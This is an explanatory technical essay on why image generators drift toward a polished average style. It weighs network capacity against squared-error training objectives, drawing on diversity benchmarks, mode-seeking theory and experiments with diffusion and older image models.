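# Why Image Generators Drift Toward an Average Style, and Whether Model Capacity or the Training Objective Is the Cause

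## What "average" means, and the two proposed causes

A text-to-image generator is a program that produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. A prompt leaves most of the picture open. "A house", for example, doesn't specify the architecture, the weather, or whether the picture should be a photograph or a watercolour. The generator fills in the rest starting from random numbers, so each run on the same prompt gives a different picture. Yet the pictures tend to look alike, with a sharp, polished, conventional style that critics often describe as an average. One explanation is that the generator's network is too small to hold the full range of pictures in its training data. Another is that the numerical target used in training favours predictions that lie in the middle.

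In *Mine, Sample, Render*, Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026) repeatedly sent the caption "A cat is curled up next to a light teddy bear" to GPT Image 2, an OpenAI generator that has since been followed by newer versions, and the pictures kept repeating the same choices. They measured variety across fifty everyday captions, with ten pictures for each, using the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set effectively contains. The score is 1 if all ten pictures are identical and 10 if no two have anything in common. GPT Image 2 averaged 2.16. When they drew combinations of details from a collection of real photographs, had a language model write them into full instructions, and sent those to the same generator, the average rose to 6.73. GPT Image 2 could therefore produce far more variety than it did from bare captions.

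### How image generators work

Many current generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a real picture and have a neural network, the denoiser, predict the clean picture from the noisy one. They calculate the prediction's squared error by squaring its difference from the true picture at each point and adding up the results. They then adjust the network's parameters to reduce this error, and repeat the process over a very large collection of captioned pictures at every strength of noise. The quantity that training minimizes is called the training objective, or loss. Some networks predict the noise instead of the clean picture, and flow-matching models mix picture and noise in different proportions. *Guidance as Variance Matching* (Backour, Lukoianov and colleagues, 2026) treats all of these as one family, since a change of variables converts each into the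 others.

When a picture is very noisy, many different clean pictures could have produced it. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the posterior mean, which is the average of those clean pictures weighted by their probability. If the clean picture is equally likely to show a black cat or a white cat in the same pose, the best prediction is a grey cat.

A finished picture need not be grey, because the generator makes a series of predictions. It starts from pure noise, uses the denoiser to predict a clean picture, and moves only part of the way toward it. It then repeats the process with the slightly less noisy picture. As the noise falls, fewer clean pictures remain compatible with the noisy one, and their average sharpens into a single image. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this as refining coarse structures into fine details. Backour and colleagues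 note that with exact posterior means and infinitely many steps, the standard procedure reproduces the distribution of the training data, with black cats and white cats in their true proportions. Real generators take a limited number of steps with an imperfect denoiser. Many also work in a latent space, a compressed representation that a separate decoder turns into pixels.

Autoregressive image models instead generate a picture as a sequence of tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. An encoder converts each training picture into tokens, and training raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct next token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. To make a picture, the program samples one token at a time from the network's probabilities until the sequence is complete, and a decoder then turns the tokens into pixels. If the training data contain equal numbers of black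 cats and white cats, the network can give each color half the probability, and sampling picks one. Next-token prediction involves no squared error, so a narrow range of output from a purely autoregressive generator would need another explanation.

Developers usually modify a generator after its first round of training. Preference tuning trains it further to make pictures that people, or a model of people's judgments, rate highly. Guidance pushes each prediction during sampling away from that of a weaker or unprompted model. Distillation trains a second network to do in a few steps what the original does in dozens. Any of these can change how varied the pictures are, whatever the size of the network or the loss used in the first round of training.

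### Three meanings of "average"

*Why Does AI Art Look Like That?* (Goree, 2025) mentions the prompt "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Statisticians call each of these kinds of output a mode, meaning that probability concentrates around it. A generator could give an "average" answer to this prompt in three different ways.

It could return a blur, with a translucent bird laid over a translucent machine. This is mode averaging, where the output falls between the modes and resembles none of them. Goree made literal averages by taking the mean colour at each position across many pictures, and had to raise the contrast to keep the results from all looking grey. No single picture from a modern generator looks like that. Older generators did blur, and in *Why does AI art look like that?*, MIT computer scientist Phillip Isola explained to Nyce that they were in effect averaging the pictures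 in their training data.

The model could also return something sharp but wrong, such as a steel bird with a hook for a beak. This happens in mode covering, when a model spreads its probability widely enough to include every mode and so gives some of it to the gaps between them. Malformed hands may be an example, though they can have other causes. Goree reproduces a Midjourney picture for "crane" that contains both a machine and a bird, which could result from mode covering or simply be a fair answer to an ambiguous word.

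The generator could instead return a wading bird in morning mist every time. Each picture would be sharp, correct and plausible, and a viewer would have to see several to notice that anything was missing. Concentrating probability on some modes and dropping others is called mode seeking, and a generator that returns only a few of the kinds of picture found in its training data has undergone mode collapse. The polished, generic picture is an average only in the sense that it is the generator's default.

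A highly capable generator can still fall back on defaults. *ACVA-Bench* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) tested six generators on 150 abstract Chinese words, with three pictures per word. GPT Image 2 conveyed the meanings best but varied its pictures least. It drew marriage as rings and hearts, and freedom as a bird in flight. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked four generators for a bride and groom at an outdoor ceremony, without naming a race, and all four drew a white couple. Its prompts were chosen because they had produced stereotyped pictures in one of the four generators, so the example illustrates a default but doesn't measure how common defaults are.

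Mode covering and mode seeking correspond to two versions of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between a model and its data. Forward KL averages over the data, so it heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something that exists, and minimising it favours covering. Reverse KL averages over the model's own samples, so it penalises samples that fall in the gaps between modes heavily but dropping a mode only slightly, and minimising it favours seeking.

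The most common score for generators, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), does not distinguish between these outcomes. It measures how much a set of generated pictures differs statistically from a set of real ones, with lower values being better. Because it combines quality and variety, a blurry but varied generator and a sharp but narrow one can get similar scores. People also have trouble judging variety unless they are told what to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation* (Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues, 2025), experts compared pairs of four-picture sets for which the right answer was known in advance. They chose correctly 30% of the time when asked only which set was more diverse, and 82.5% of the time when asked about a specific attribute, such as the colour of an apple.

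A generator can vary a lot in one attribute and hardly at all in another. For *An Incredibly Average Face*, Hartmann generated 31,200 portraits by combining each of 780 prompts with each of 40 seeds, the numbers that fix the starting noise. Changing the seed mostly changed the composition. The colours followed the style named in the prompt, and pictures of the same style clustered when software sorted them by their pixels.

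### The claim that AI art is an average

Outside computer science, the claim that generative models produce averages is mostly a criticism of culture. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted in *A Mean Defense* (Bauman, 2025), says that language models "take an average of the choices that other writers have made". The artist Hito Steyerl argues in the 2023 essay *Mean Images* that generated pictures "converge around the average, the median; hallucinated mediocrity". Steyerl compares them to the composites of Francis Galton, the Victorian eugenicist who superimposed portrait photographs to produce the face of a type. When Steyerl asked the generator Stable Diffusion for "an image of hito steyerl", it returned an unflattering elderly face. Steyerl concludes that this face reflects society's mean, as filtered through the pictures that happen to be on the internet.

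Some readers take "average" literally. Hartmann, for example, describes a generated cat as an average of all the depictions of cats in the training data. The same article cites Steyerl's observation that mean images often show unattainable extremes, such as anorexic bodies, whereas the arithmetic mean of real bodies would not be anorexic. Steyerl's "mean" is closer to a norm, what a culture holds up as standard, than to a statistical average.

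Bauman replies that a generator samples from a distribution rather than blending its training pictures. A program that has learned the pattern of human faces draws new faces with different skin, hair and lighting, not one blurry composite. This is right about the finished pictures and refutes the claim that they are literal averages, but it doesn't explain why they look so similar. A generator can sample correctly from a distribution that is far too narrow. In a diffusion model, the denoiser is also trained to predict an average at every step, even though the finished picture is not one.

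Bauman also attributes dull pictures to dull prompts, and the rise from 2.16 to 6.73 with more detailed instructions gives this some support. *Artistic Context, GenAI, and the Dilution of Intention* (Erickson, 2025) reports an interview in which Chiang makes the related complaint that generative AI is all small inputs and big outputs, and that a short prompt offers too few degrees of freedom to control a picture. On both views, the user leaves most of the choices to the program, but why it makes them the same way each time is a technical question.

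### Capacity or the objective

A network's capacity is how complicated a function it can represent, which depends on its size and architecture. Pictures differ in too many fine ways for a network with a fixed number of parameters to represent them all. The capacity explanation is that the network keeps the distinctions that matter most often and drops the rest, so it reproduces an unusual photographer's style as the most similar common one.

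Architecture can impose limits that size alone does not remove. Quanta Magazine describes two in diffusion models. They work on one small patch of pixels at a time, and a shift in the input produces the same shift in the output. These limits would more naturally explain a body with misplaced parts than a uniform style. Limited capacity also does not by itself determine which sort of average will result. A model too simple for its data can assign probability to the gaps between modes or drop modes, depending on which mismatch its training objective penalises.

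The training-objective explanation starts from squared error, which penalizes large errors disproportionately. When the answer is uncertain, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is therefore the mean. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026), in *Breaking the Lock-in*, apply this to the first steps of sampling, when the picture is almost pure noise and the prompt is nearly the only information available. The network then minimizes the loss by predicting the average picture for that prompt, and they argue that this commits every run to much the same layout. In Stable Diffusion 3, they compared 100 seeds per prompt and found that the spatial average of the network's internal features was nearly the same across seeds. This average made up 51.2% of the signal in the layer they examined. They also attribute part of this to the network, since neural networks tend to fit broad, smooth patterns before fine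 ones.

However, agreement between seeds in the first steps is not itself a fault, because even an exact denoiser would begin every run near the same mean and, over enough steps, still recover the full variety of the data. Stronger evidence is that the layouts of the finished pictures changed substantially when Kwon and colleagues weakened the shared component early in sampling.

In their simplest forms the two explanations predict different results when an experimenter changes one thing and holds the rest fixed.

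| Change | If capacity is the cause | If the objective is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| A larger network, same data and loss | Variety grows and unusual styles return | Little improvement, since a better network only comes closer to the same averages |
| A different loss, same network | The failure may change its form, but something is still lost | Variety returns |
| Different sampling, same trained network | Kinds of picture that the network cannot represent stay missing | More and smaller steps help, since the sampler commits less to each early average |

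The capacity explanation also predicts that asking for a missing kind of picture by name should fail. The fifty captions from Triaridis and colleagues count against a strong version of the explanation, but they described ordinary scenes, which any network would probably keep. Rarer styles are a harder test. In Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI's Mysterious "Black Box"?*, Noam Elcott and Tim Trombley asked Stable Diffusion XL, a leading open generator of 2024, for a mother and child on the back of a truck, as photographed by Dorothea Lange, who documented the rural poor during the Great Depression. The result resembled a Hollywood publicity still, with smooth skin and shiny white teeth. They then fine-tuned the model on roughly 1,000 of Lange's photographs by training a small add-on without changing the architecture, and the new pictures looked like Lange's.

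A network of that size can evidently make pictures like Lange's. This does not show whether it could hold the styles of ten thousand photographers at once, because a network fine-tuned on one style no longer has to keep the others. The loss does not look decisive here either, since the fine-tuning changed the data, and fine-tuning of this sort ordinarily keeps the squared error.

### Guidance, preference tuning and data selection

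Elcott and Trombley blame aesthetic scoring, which favours pictures that rate well for beauty and composition, but they did not test it separately. The experts Nyce interviewed in 2024 offered several causes and thought that more than one probably contributed. Training data are full of stock photography and fantasy illustration. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, said that most models filter pictures for aesthetic quality both before training and after generation. Human ratings may steer a model toward dramatic sunsets, and a company may prefer a look that sells. Two Adobe executives similarly attributed the distinct look of AI art to the training pictures and the tastes of the people who train or evaluate the models.

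If guidance is responsible for the average style, turning it down should restore variety without any change to the trained network. If preference tuning is responsible, the model should be more varied before tuning than after. If data selection is responsible, the style should change when the training data changes, regardless of the network's size or the loss used to train it.

They also fit the attractiveness of the house style, which the other two explanations handle badly. Nyce describes bright, saturated colours, beautiful people and dramatic lighting, which are not typical of real photographs. Squared error pulls predictions toward the centre of the training data, and a shortage of capacity merges unusual pictures into common ones. Either could make the output narrower, but neither explains why it would become more attractive, unless the training pictures were already that way.

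These causes are hard to separate by comparing released products, because the products differ in too many ways at once. *Epistemic calibration*, an essay that compares OpenAI's DALL-E 2 with later image generators, lists three differences that might matter: DALL-E 2 had different training data, had no preference tuning, and worked directly in pixels, whereas the later systems use a latent space that may restrict their range of colours.

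## Measurements of sameness in released image generators

In most measurements of released generators, repeated runs of one prompt vary less than real photographs do, or less than an even spread of the possible answers would. Results are less consistent on whether newer generators produce less variety than older ones, partly because researchers count different things as variety.

### How researchers measure variety

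GPT Image 2 averaged a Vendi score of 2.16 out of 10 for short captions. To compute the score for n pictures, a researcher turns each picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together, and fills an n-by-n table K with the similarity of every pair. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ), where the λ are the eigenvalues of K/n. Identical pictures give a single non-zero eigenvalue of 1 and the minimum score of 1, while pictures with nothing in common give n eigenvalues of 1/n and the maximum score of n. Different embeddings can give different scores for the same pictures. Albuquerque and colleagues compared the score with human judgments of which of two sets was more varied, and it matched people about 65% of the time, rising to about 80% on pairs where people had counted a large difference.

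*GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) measures how much named attributes vary across generated pictures. A language model lists the attributes of a thing that can vary, such as the shape of a cookie, and the values each can take. A program that answers questions about pictures then records the shape in every generated picture. The score is the entropy of these answers divided by its maximum, so it is 0 if every cookie has the same shape and 1 if all shapes are equally common. With only two possible shapes, a generator that drew 98% of its cookies round would score 0.14. In a check on 1,000 pictures, the program's answers matched the majority of human annotators 90.2% of the time.

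Scores that compare generated pictures with real ones, such as FID and recall, can miss this kind of repetition. Recall estimates the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. Rassin and colleagues measured how much the attributes in pictures from three Stable Diffusion models differed from those in the LAION collections of web images. This difference correlated only weakly with FID and recall, with coefficients between −0.20 and 0.12.

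Measured sameness also depends on whether the researcher compares pictures from one prompt or from many. *Consistency-diversity-realism Pareto fronts of conditional image generative models* (Astolfi, Careil and colleagues, 2024) separates conditional diversity, the variety among pictures from one prompt, from marginal diversity, the variety across all prompts. Complaints about sameness usually concern conditional diversity. PerCo, a model in the study that compresses and reconstructs pictures, had the highest marginal diversity and the lowest conditional diversity among the models that take a picture as input, because its reconstructions covered the whole collection but repeated reconstructions of one picture hardly differed.

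### Repeated runs of one prompt

Rassin and colleagues tested twelve open generators, all versions of Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF or FLUX.1, on 100 everyday things. They wrote six prompts for each thing, and each generator made 100 pictures per prompt, for a total of 60,000 pictures per generator and 720,000 overall. The average diversity score was 0.57 and the highest was 0.64. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 for a princess at a children's party, whom it consistently drew as white and wearing a dress and tiara.

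Even a generator that matched the world exactly would score below 1, the score for an even spread, because most real cookies are round. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) uses a fairer standard, comparing real and generated pictures that have the same labels. At 20,000 pictures, real photographs from ImageNet, a standard labelled collection, scored 54.15 on a measure of variety given the label. The generators DiT-XL-2 and LDM came fairly close, at 49.95 and 47.86. ADM, an earlier diffusion model, scored only 22.47, and BigGAN, which is not a diffusion model, scored 17.04. DiT-XL-2 and ADM are both diffusion models, so diffusion training alone does not determine how far a generator falls short of real photographs. In a comparison that used captions from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, real pictures again varied most, and Stable Diffusion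 XL came closest among the generators.

Some recent generators return nearly the same picture every time. In *T-DIG*, Khanuja, Gandikota and colleagues (2026) showed people default pictures for a prompt and asked what they wanted to vary, such as the breed of a dog. They collected 405 requests, roughly 100 for each of four generators, and measured variety in the requested attribute with a Vendi score rescaled from 0 to 1. In sets of four default pictures, Qwen-Image scored 0.12 and FLUX.2 klein 0.14, or about 1.4 distinct pictures out of four. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 scored 0.20 and 0.21, or about 1.6. People chose the attribute after seeing the defaults and probably picked one that hardly varied, so the scores are likely lower than they would be for other attributes.

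GPT Image 2 drew rings and hearts for marriage, but Wang and colleagues found that another generator drew alternatives, so the prompt does not always force the repetition.

### Older and newer generators

Astolfi and colleagues asked whether image generators had become less varied as they improved. They used four open generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1, XL and XL-Turbo, to make ten pictures for each of 5,000 COCO captions. They varied the strength of guidance, except in XL-Turbo, and the strictness of a filter that keeps only the pictures closest to the caption. For each setting they measured consistency (whether the picture matches its caption), realism and diversity. They then identified the Pareto front, the settings for which no alternative tested was better on one measure without being worse on another.

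Versions 1.5 and 2.1 produced the most diverse points on the front, and XL produced the most consistent. XL-Turbo, a distilled version of XL, was slightly more realistic than version 2.1 but much less diverse. Consistency and realism tended to rise together, and diversity fell as they rose. The comparison covers many guidance strengths, so the older versions' greater diversity doesn't depend on one default setting. In another test, with 162 prompts that each named an object and a world region, version 1.5 appeared on the front for every region.

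The scores from Rassin and colleagues also fall, from 0.64 for Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 0.59 for XL and 0.47 for Stable Diffusion 3. They report a correlation of −0.7 between a generator's size and its score, whereas larger generators should score higher if limited capacity were the cause. But Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, scored the same as FLUX.1-dev, which has 12 billion. Three sizes of DeepFloyd IF, the study's closest thing to a controlled comparison, scored 0.64, 0.62 and 0.61. Release date may therefore matter more than size.

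Albuquerque and colleagues found the opposite trend. They used five generators to make twenty pictures for each of 86 pairs of a thing and an attribute, such as apples and their colour, and had people compare the variety in sets of eight. No generator was significantly more varied than Imagen 3 or Flux 1.1, and the older Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2 were not significantly more varied than any other. People judged only the named attribute, so the newer generators could still have a narrower range of lighting or composition.

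Like the comparison of DALL-E 2 with its successors, none of these comparisons can identify a cause, because too much changes between releases and the makers of closed systems rarely disclose what they changed. Some commercial services also rewrite prompts without showing the user, as Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) note in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. This rewriting will make a narrow generator look varied if it adds different details on each run, or a varied generator look narrow if it adds the same polished phrases every time.

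### House styles

Image generators can each produce a narrow range of pictures without sharing the same average style. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) reports that one generator's pictures for a given prompt differ only subtly from seed to seed, while pictures from different generators differ in consistent ways. Each generator's pictures form tight clusters, which makes it possible to identify the generator that produced a picture. *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) finds that four recent open generators, HiDream, FLUX.2, Hunyuan-Image and Qwen-Image, are also easy to tell apart and that each has its own stylistic preferences. That study used one default configuration per generator, so the differences could come from the sampler, the guidance or the decoder as well as from training. These distinct styles are evidence against the idea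 that every generator returns the average picture of the internet, although training on different pictures would also produce different averages.

Goree's pixel-by-pixel averages are a small example of sameness. In the average of many Midjourney pictures, the top third is blue around the edges, while the average of real photographs from ImageNet has no such band. Goree connects the band with the rule of thirds, which beginning photographers learn as a way to divide up a picture. Goree also reproduces plots of the level of detail in each collection. The Midjourney pictures have much less fine texture than the real ones, which fits Midjourney's smooth look.

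Pictures collected from the internet also reflect the habits of the people who wrote the prompts. *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) analysed over six million prompts from CivitAI, a site where people share versions of Stable Diffusion. Between October 2023 and April 2024, duplicates made up 40% to 50% of submissions. Pictures also tended to vary less when their prompts were worded more similarly. Some of the sameness of AI pictures online would therefore remain even if the generators were perfectly varied.

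### Unfamiliar prompts

Simonen and colleagues studied what Midjourney generates when the words in a prompt were probably rare or absent in its training data. They wrote 130 prompts, including invented names, misspelt words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog, and generated four pictures from each. Two of the researchers sorted the 520 pictures by eye and found ten recurring motifs, which they call default images. One of these, a woman with a bird on her head, appeared in response to unrelated prompts.

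The researchers used the same seed for all of these runs, which makes repetition more likely. If a prompt carries no information, the starting noise alone determines the picture, so even a perfect generator would return the same picture for every such prompt. When they changed the seed, the same prompt gave different defaults that shared only some motifs.

A larger test on prompts from real users mostly avoids this problem, because most of the pictures came from random seeds. The researchers collected 189,432 prompts of at most 25 characters from Midjourney's public channels, with 757,728 pictures made between 2022 and 2025. They grouped pictures that looked alike and discarded every group whose prompts had similar words or meanings. The remaining 4,715 groups held 36,243 pictures, or just under 5% of the total. This figure applies only to very short prompts and depends on the similarity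 thresholds, so it doesn't measure how common default images are on Midjourney as a whole. The ten motifs from the first test did not reappear.

An uninformative prompt rules out almost nothing, so the images it produces should be as varied as the training data. Recurring motifs suggest some mode seeking, though about 95% of the images belonged to no group with a recurring motif. The motifs also changed between major versions of Midjourney, so they are not a fixed feature of image generation. Adding a phrase such as "in the style of cubism" changed the look of a default image but kept its motif, while familiar words in a longer prompt replaced the motif.

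### Passing a picture back and forth

The most striking convergence appears in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* (Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau, 2025), which ran two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, and LLaVA, a model that describes pictures, wrote a caption of up to 50 words, which became the next prompt. The study used 100 starting prompts, chosen to differ as much as possible, and ran each at seven settings of randomness in the captions, for 700 runs of 100 rounds each.

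One run began with a prime minister reading strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended in a luxurious room decorated in red. The other runs also moved away from their starting points, and the amount of change per round leveled off after about 20 rounds. The final captions fell into 12 groups that the researchers call "visual elevator music", including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals, palatial interiors and cities at night.

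The number 12 is approximate. The researchers grouped the captions with k-means, which divides any data into as many groups as the user requests, and they chose the number by a rule of thumb. When they analysed each randomness setting separately, the same procedure gave between 14 and 20 groups. The pooled captions include the captions from every setting, so they can't really contain fewer kinds.

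Repeated captioning also loses information by itself. Fifty words cannot record everything in a picture, so the generator has to fill in the rest in every round, and even flawless models would eventually lose the starting prompt. People who pass a story or drawing along a chain from memory also drift toward what they expect. But this loss of information does not explain why the final pictures are so alike. If both models were exact and consistent with each other about which captions belong to which pictures, the loop would amount to a standard statistical procedure called Gibbs sampling, and over many rounds it would produce pictures as varied as their training data.

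Something else must therefore have caused the narrow endings, and the experiment leaves several possibilities. LLaVA was instructed to describe each picture "in vivid, artistic terms", which may have favoured subjects such as cathedrals over ordinary ones such as car parks. Stable Diffusion XL's usual strong guidance may also have contributed. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training data, which reflect what people choose to photograph. In a few longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, the pictures sometimes kept one motif for hundreds of rounds and then switched to another generic one.

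The captioning model may affect the drift more than the generator does. Hintze and colleagues paired four generators with four captioning models and ran each pair in a loop from 40 prompts. The captioning model explained 13.6% of the variation in how much the captions changed per round, and the generator explained 0.2%. These figures measure how fast the images drift, not where they end up, but every pair ended in groups of similar pictures. The loop is therefore weak evidence about the generator's own training objective or capacity.

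### What a generator does and what it can do

A generator that always draws wooden tables may be unable to draw a glass one, or it may draw one only when the prompt specifies glass. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured these two problems separately in *DIMCIM*. They wrote 930 plain prompts about 30 everyday things (for example, "A table in a living room") and 14,641 versions that each added one attribute, such as a colour or material. They generated 30 pictures for each detailed prompt and the same total number for the plain prompts.

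A program estimated how likely each picture was to show each attribute. For an attribute a, such as glass, S(a) is the average estimate for a minus the average estimate for the other attributes of the same type. The Does-It score is 1 minus the average absolute value of S(a) on plain prompts, so it is high when no material dominates. The Can-It score is the average of S(a) on prompts that specify a, so it is high when the generator draws the requested attribute. Every row of the table except the last used a guidance strength of 7.5.

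| Generator | Parameters | Does-It score | Can-It score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1.5 billion | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| Flow-Int, a proprietary model | 1.9 billion | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 8.1 billion | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 0.785 | 0.326 |
| Flow-Int with guidance of 2.0 | 1.9 billion | 0.839 | 0.261 |

Teotia and colleagues conclude that larger generators can do more and vary less by default. But the differences in default variety are small. The four generators' Does-It scores span 0.030, which is less than the 0.037 change from adjusting the guidance in Flow-Int. FLUX.1-dev also has a lower Can-It score than the smaller Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

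On plain prompts, all four generators tended to draw passenger aircraft, wooden tables and perched birds. When prompted for a military aircraft, a glass table or a flying bird, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew it.

Khanuja and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale. They trained a language model to turn one prompt into four that differed in the attribute a user wanted to vary, and left the image generators unchanged. All four images started from the same noise, so any difference between them came from the words. Variety in the requested attribute rose 2.3-fold on average across the four open generators, while the match with the original prompt fell by less than 2%. Variety also rose in GPT Image 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. The researchers had trained the language model to raise the same score they reported, which could inflate the gain, but human raters confirmed it,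 giving the new sets 7.4 to 8.3 out of 10 for variety, against 2.4 to 3.9 for the defaults. Other researchers have recovered variety by changing only the starting noise.

These results matter because a generator that can produce a style on request cannot have lost it for lack of capacity. The network must represent the style in some form, so something else keeps it out of the default pictures. A defender of the capacity explanation could reply that a small network might learn to draw both kinds of table but not how often to draw each. But the proportions are much simpler than the appearance of glass, so it would be odd for a network to have room only for the appearance.

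Some requests do fail. All four generators tended to put pillows on a bed even when the prompt specified none. Flow-Int had trouble drawing convertible cars, which the two larger generators could draw. This is consistent with a capacity limit, but the generators' training data also differed. Khanuja and colleagues could not reliably change the camera angle by changing the prompt. A failed request does not prove that the network can't represent what was requested. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large drew birds with closed wings on plain prompts but had trouble doing so when the prompt specified closed wings, so the fault must lie in how it handles the request.

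Teotia and colleagues also compared defaults with training data. They trained a version of Flow-Int only on CC12M, a public collection of about 12 million captioned pictures, and scored attributes in the training and generated pictures in the same way. The scores had a correlation of 0.85, so attributes that dominated the training pictures usually dominated the defaults too. However, the generator did not draw flying birds on plain prompts, even though they were relatively common in the training data. Part of the agreement may come from using the same program to score both sets of pictures. A correlation cannot show whether a generator copies an imbalance or exaggerates it. If 60% of the tables in the training data were wooden and 95% of the generated ones were, the correlation could still be high.

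## What squared error rewards

If 60% of the tables in a generator's training pictures are wooden, the generator's training loss helps determine whether it copies that share or exaggerates it. A simple version of the training-objective explanation is that squared error penalizes large errors more than it rewards perfection. The arithmetic is correct. Cutting an error from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers its square by 0.19 (from 1 to 0.81), while cutting an error from 0.1 to 0 lowers its square by only 0.01. Under absolute error, which uses the size of each error without squaring it, both changes lower the loss by 0.1.

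Squared error leads to averages only when the input leaves several answers open. If the input determines the answer, a network can bring the error to zero by giving exactly that answer. If several answers are possible, a guess that matches one exactly can be far off for the others, and those large errors add more to the total than the exact match removes.

### The best single guess

Suppose a network has to predict the brightness of one pixel of fur on the cat from earlier, which is equally likely to be black (−1) or white (+1). The squared error of a guess g is (1 − g)² if the cat is white and (1 + g)² if it is black, which averages to 1 + g². Guessing 0, a mid-grey, gives an error of 1 every time. Guessing +1 gives an error of 0 for a white cat and 4 for a black one, or 2 on average. Grey therefore has half the average error of white, even though the cat is never grey.

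The same holds for any uncertain quantity Y with mean μ. Writing Y − g as (Y − μ) + (μ − g) and squaring gives

E[(Y − g)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − g)²,

because the cross term contains E[Y − μ], which is zero. The variance is the same whatever the guess, and the second term disappears only when g = μ. The mean is therefore the one best guess. For a network that sees an input X, the argument applies separately to each value of X, so the best prediction is the posterior mean E[Y | X]. In a picture, each pixel gets its own mean.

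If 60% of the cats are white (+1) and 40% are black (−1), the prediction that minimizes squared error is the mean, 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is slightly lighter than mid-grey. The prediction that minimizes absolute error is the median, which is white.

| Guess | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (white) | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 (light grey) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 0 (mid-grey) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
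| −1 (black) | 2.40 | 1.20 |

Absolute error is lowest at the median, which here is +1. The network now predicts a colour that real cats have, but it predicts white every time and never black. With an even split between white and black cats, every guess from −1 to +1 has the same average absolute error of 1, so the loss does not favour white or black over grey.

With cross-entropy, the loss used in next-token prediction, the network outputs a probability instead of a brightness. If p is the predicted probability that the fur is white, the loss is −ln p for a white cat and −ln(1 − p) for a black one. With the 60/40 split, the average loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6. A program that samples from this prediction will draw white cats 60% of the time and black cats 40%. This mix of colours depends on sampling. Averaging the two colours by their predicted probabilities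 gives 0.2 again, and always choosing the more likely colour gives only +1.

### Blur in one-shot models

Before diffusion models became common, many image networks produced their whole output in one pass, and researchers trained them on pixel errors. The +1/−1 example describes these networks almost exactly.

Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun (2015), in *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error*, trained networks to predict the next frame of a video from the previous four. They explained the blur in the predictions with the same argument, that if a pixel has two equally likely values, their average minimises squared error even if it almost never occurs. The blur grew worse further into the future, where more outcomes are possible. They expected absolute error to reduce the problem but not remove it, since the network would then predict the median of the possible values.

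Their measurements partly separate the effect of the network's design from that of its loss. Replacing a network that worked at one resolution with one that worked at four left the sharpness score at 24.7, barely above the 24.6 for simply repeating the last frame. Replacing squared error with absolute error raised it to 24.8. Adding two more terms to the loss raised it to 25.4. One penalised mismatched edges, and the other came from a discriminator, a second network trained to tell real frames from predicted ones. Training against a discriminator is called adversarial training. The best model also had extra training on larger patches, so the loss may not account for the whole gain. The theory also doesn't predict every detail of the results. The network trained on absolute error beat the one trained on squared error even on a score that rises as squared error falls.

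Upscaling a small picture raises the same difficulty, because many sharp textures shrink to the same few pixels. *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (Ledig, Theis and colleagues, 2016) describes a network that enlarges pictures fourfold in each direction. The network was first trained on squared error, then trained further with an adversarial loss and a loss that compares images by their features in an image-recognition network instead of by their pixels. Twenty-six people rated the results from 1 to 5. On 100 test photographs, the squared-error version was closer to the originals pixel by pixel, but its ratings averaged 2.29, against 3.56 for the version with further training and 4.46 for the originals.

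An earlier network with only three layers scored 1.87 in the same test. Using a network with 16 blocks of layers, still trained with squared error, raised the score by about 0.4 points, and changing the loss raised it by about 1.3. The two squared-error networks differed in more than size, so this is only a rough comparison of capacity with the objective. It also covers only sharpness, not variety. The retrained network always returns the same enlargement of a given picture, so it avoids the average by producing one plausible answer.

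The effect of averaging is easy to see when a network colours black-and-white photographs, because the mean of several bright colours is greyish. *Colorful Image Colorization* (Zhang, Isola and Efros, 2016) compares different losses using one network design trained on 1.3 million photographs. For cross-entropy, the researchers divided the possible colours into 313 bins and had the network predict a probability for each. They then showed people a real photograph beside a recoloured one and asked which was fake, so a perfect method would fool people half the time.

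| Training of the same network | How often it fooled people |
|---|---|
| Squared error | 21.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 25.2% |
| Cross-entropy, with extra weight on rare colours | 32.3% |

The first improvement is in the expected direction, but at four percentage points it barely exceeds the statistical error of the comparison. The second is larger and has a different explanation. Clouds, pavement, dirt and walls fill so much of ordinary photographs that dull pixels outnumber vivid ones by orders of magnitude. A network can therefore learn dull colours from the data even when its loss doesn't reward averaging.

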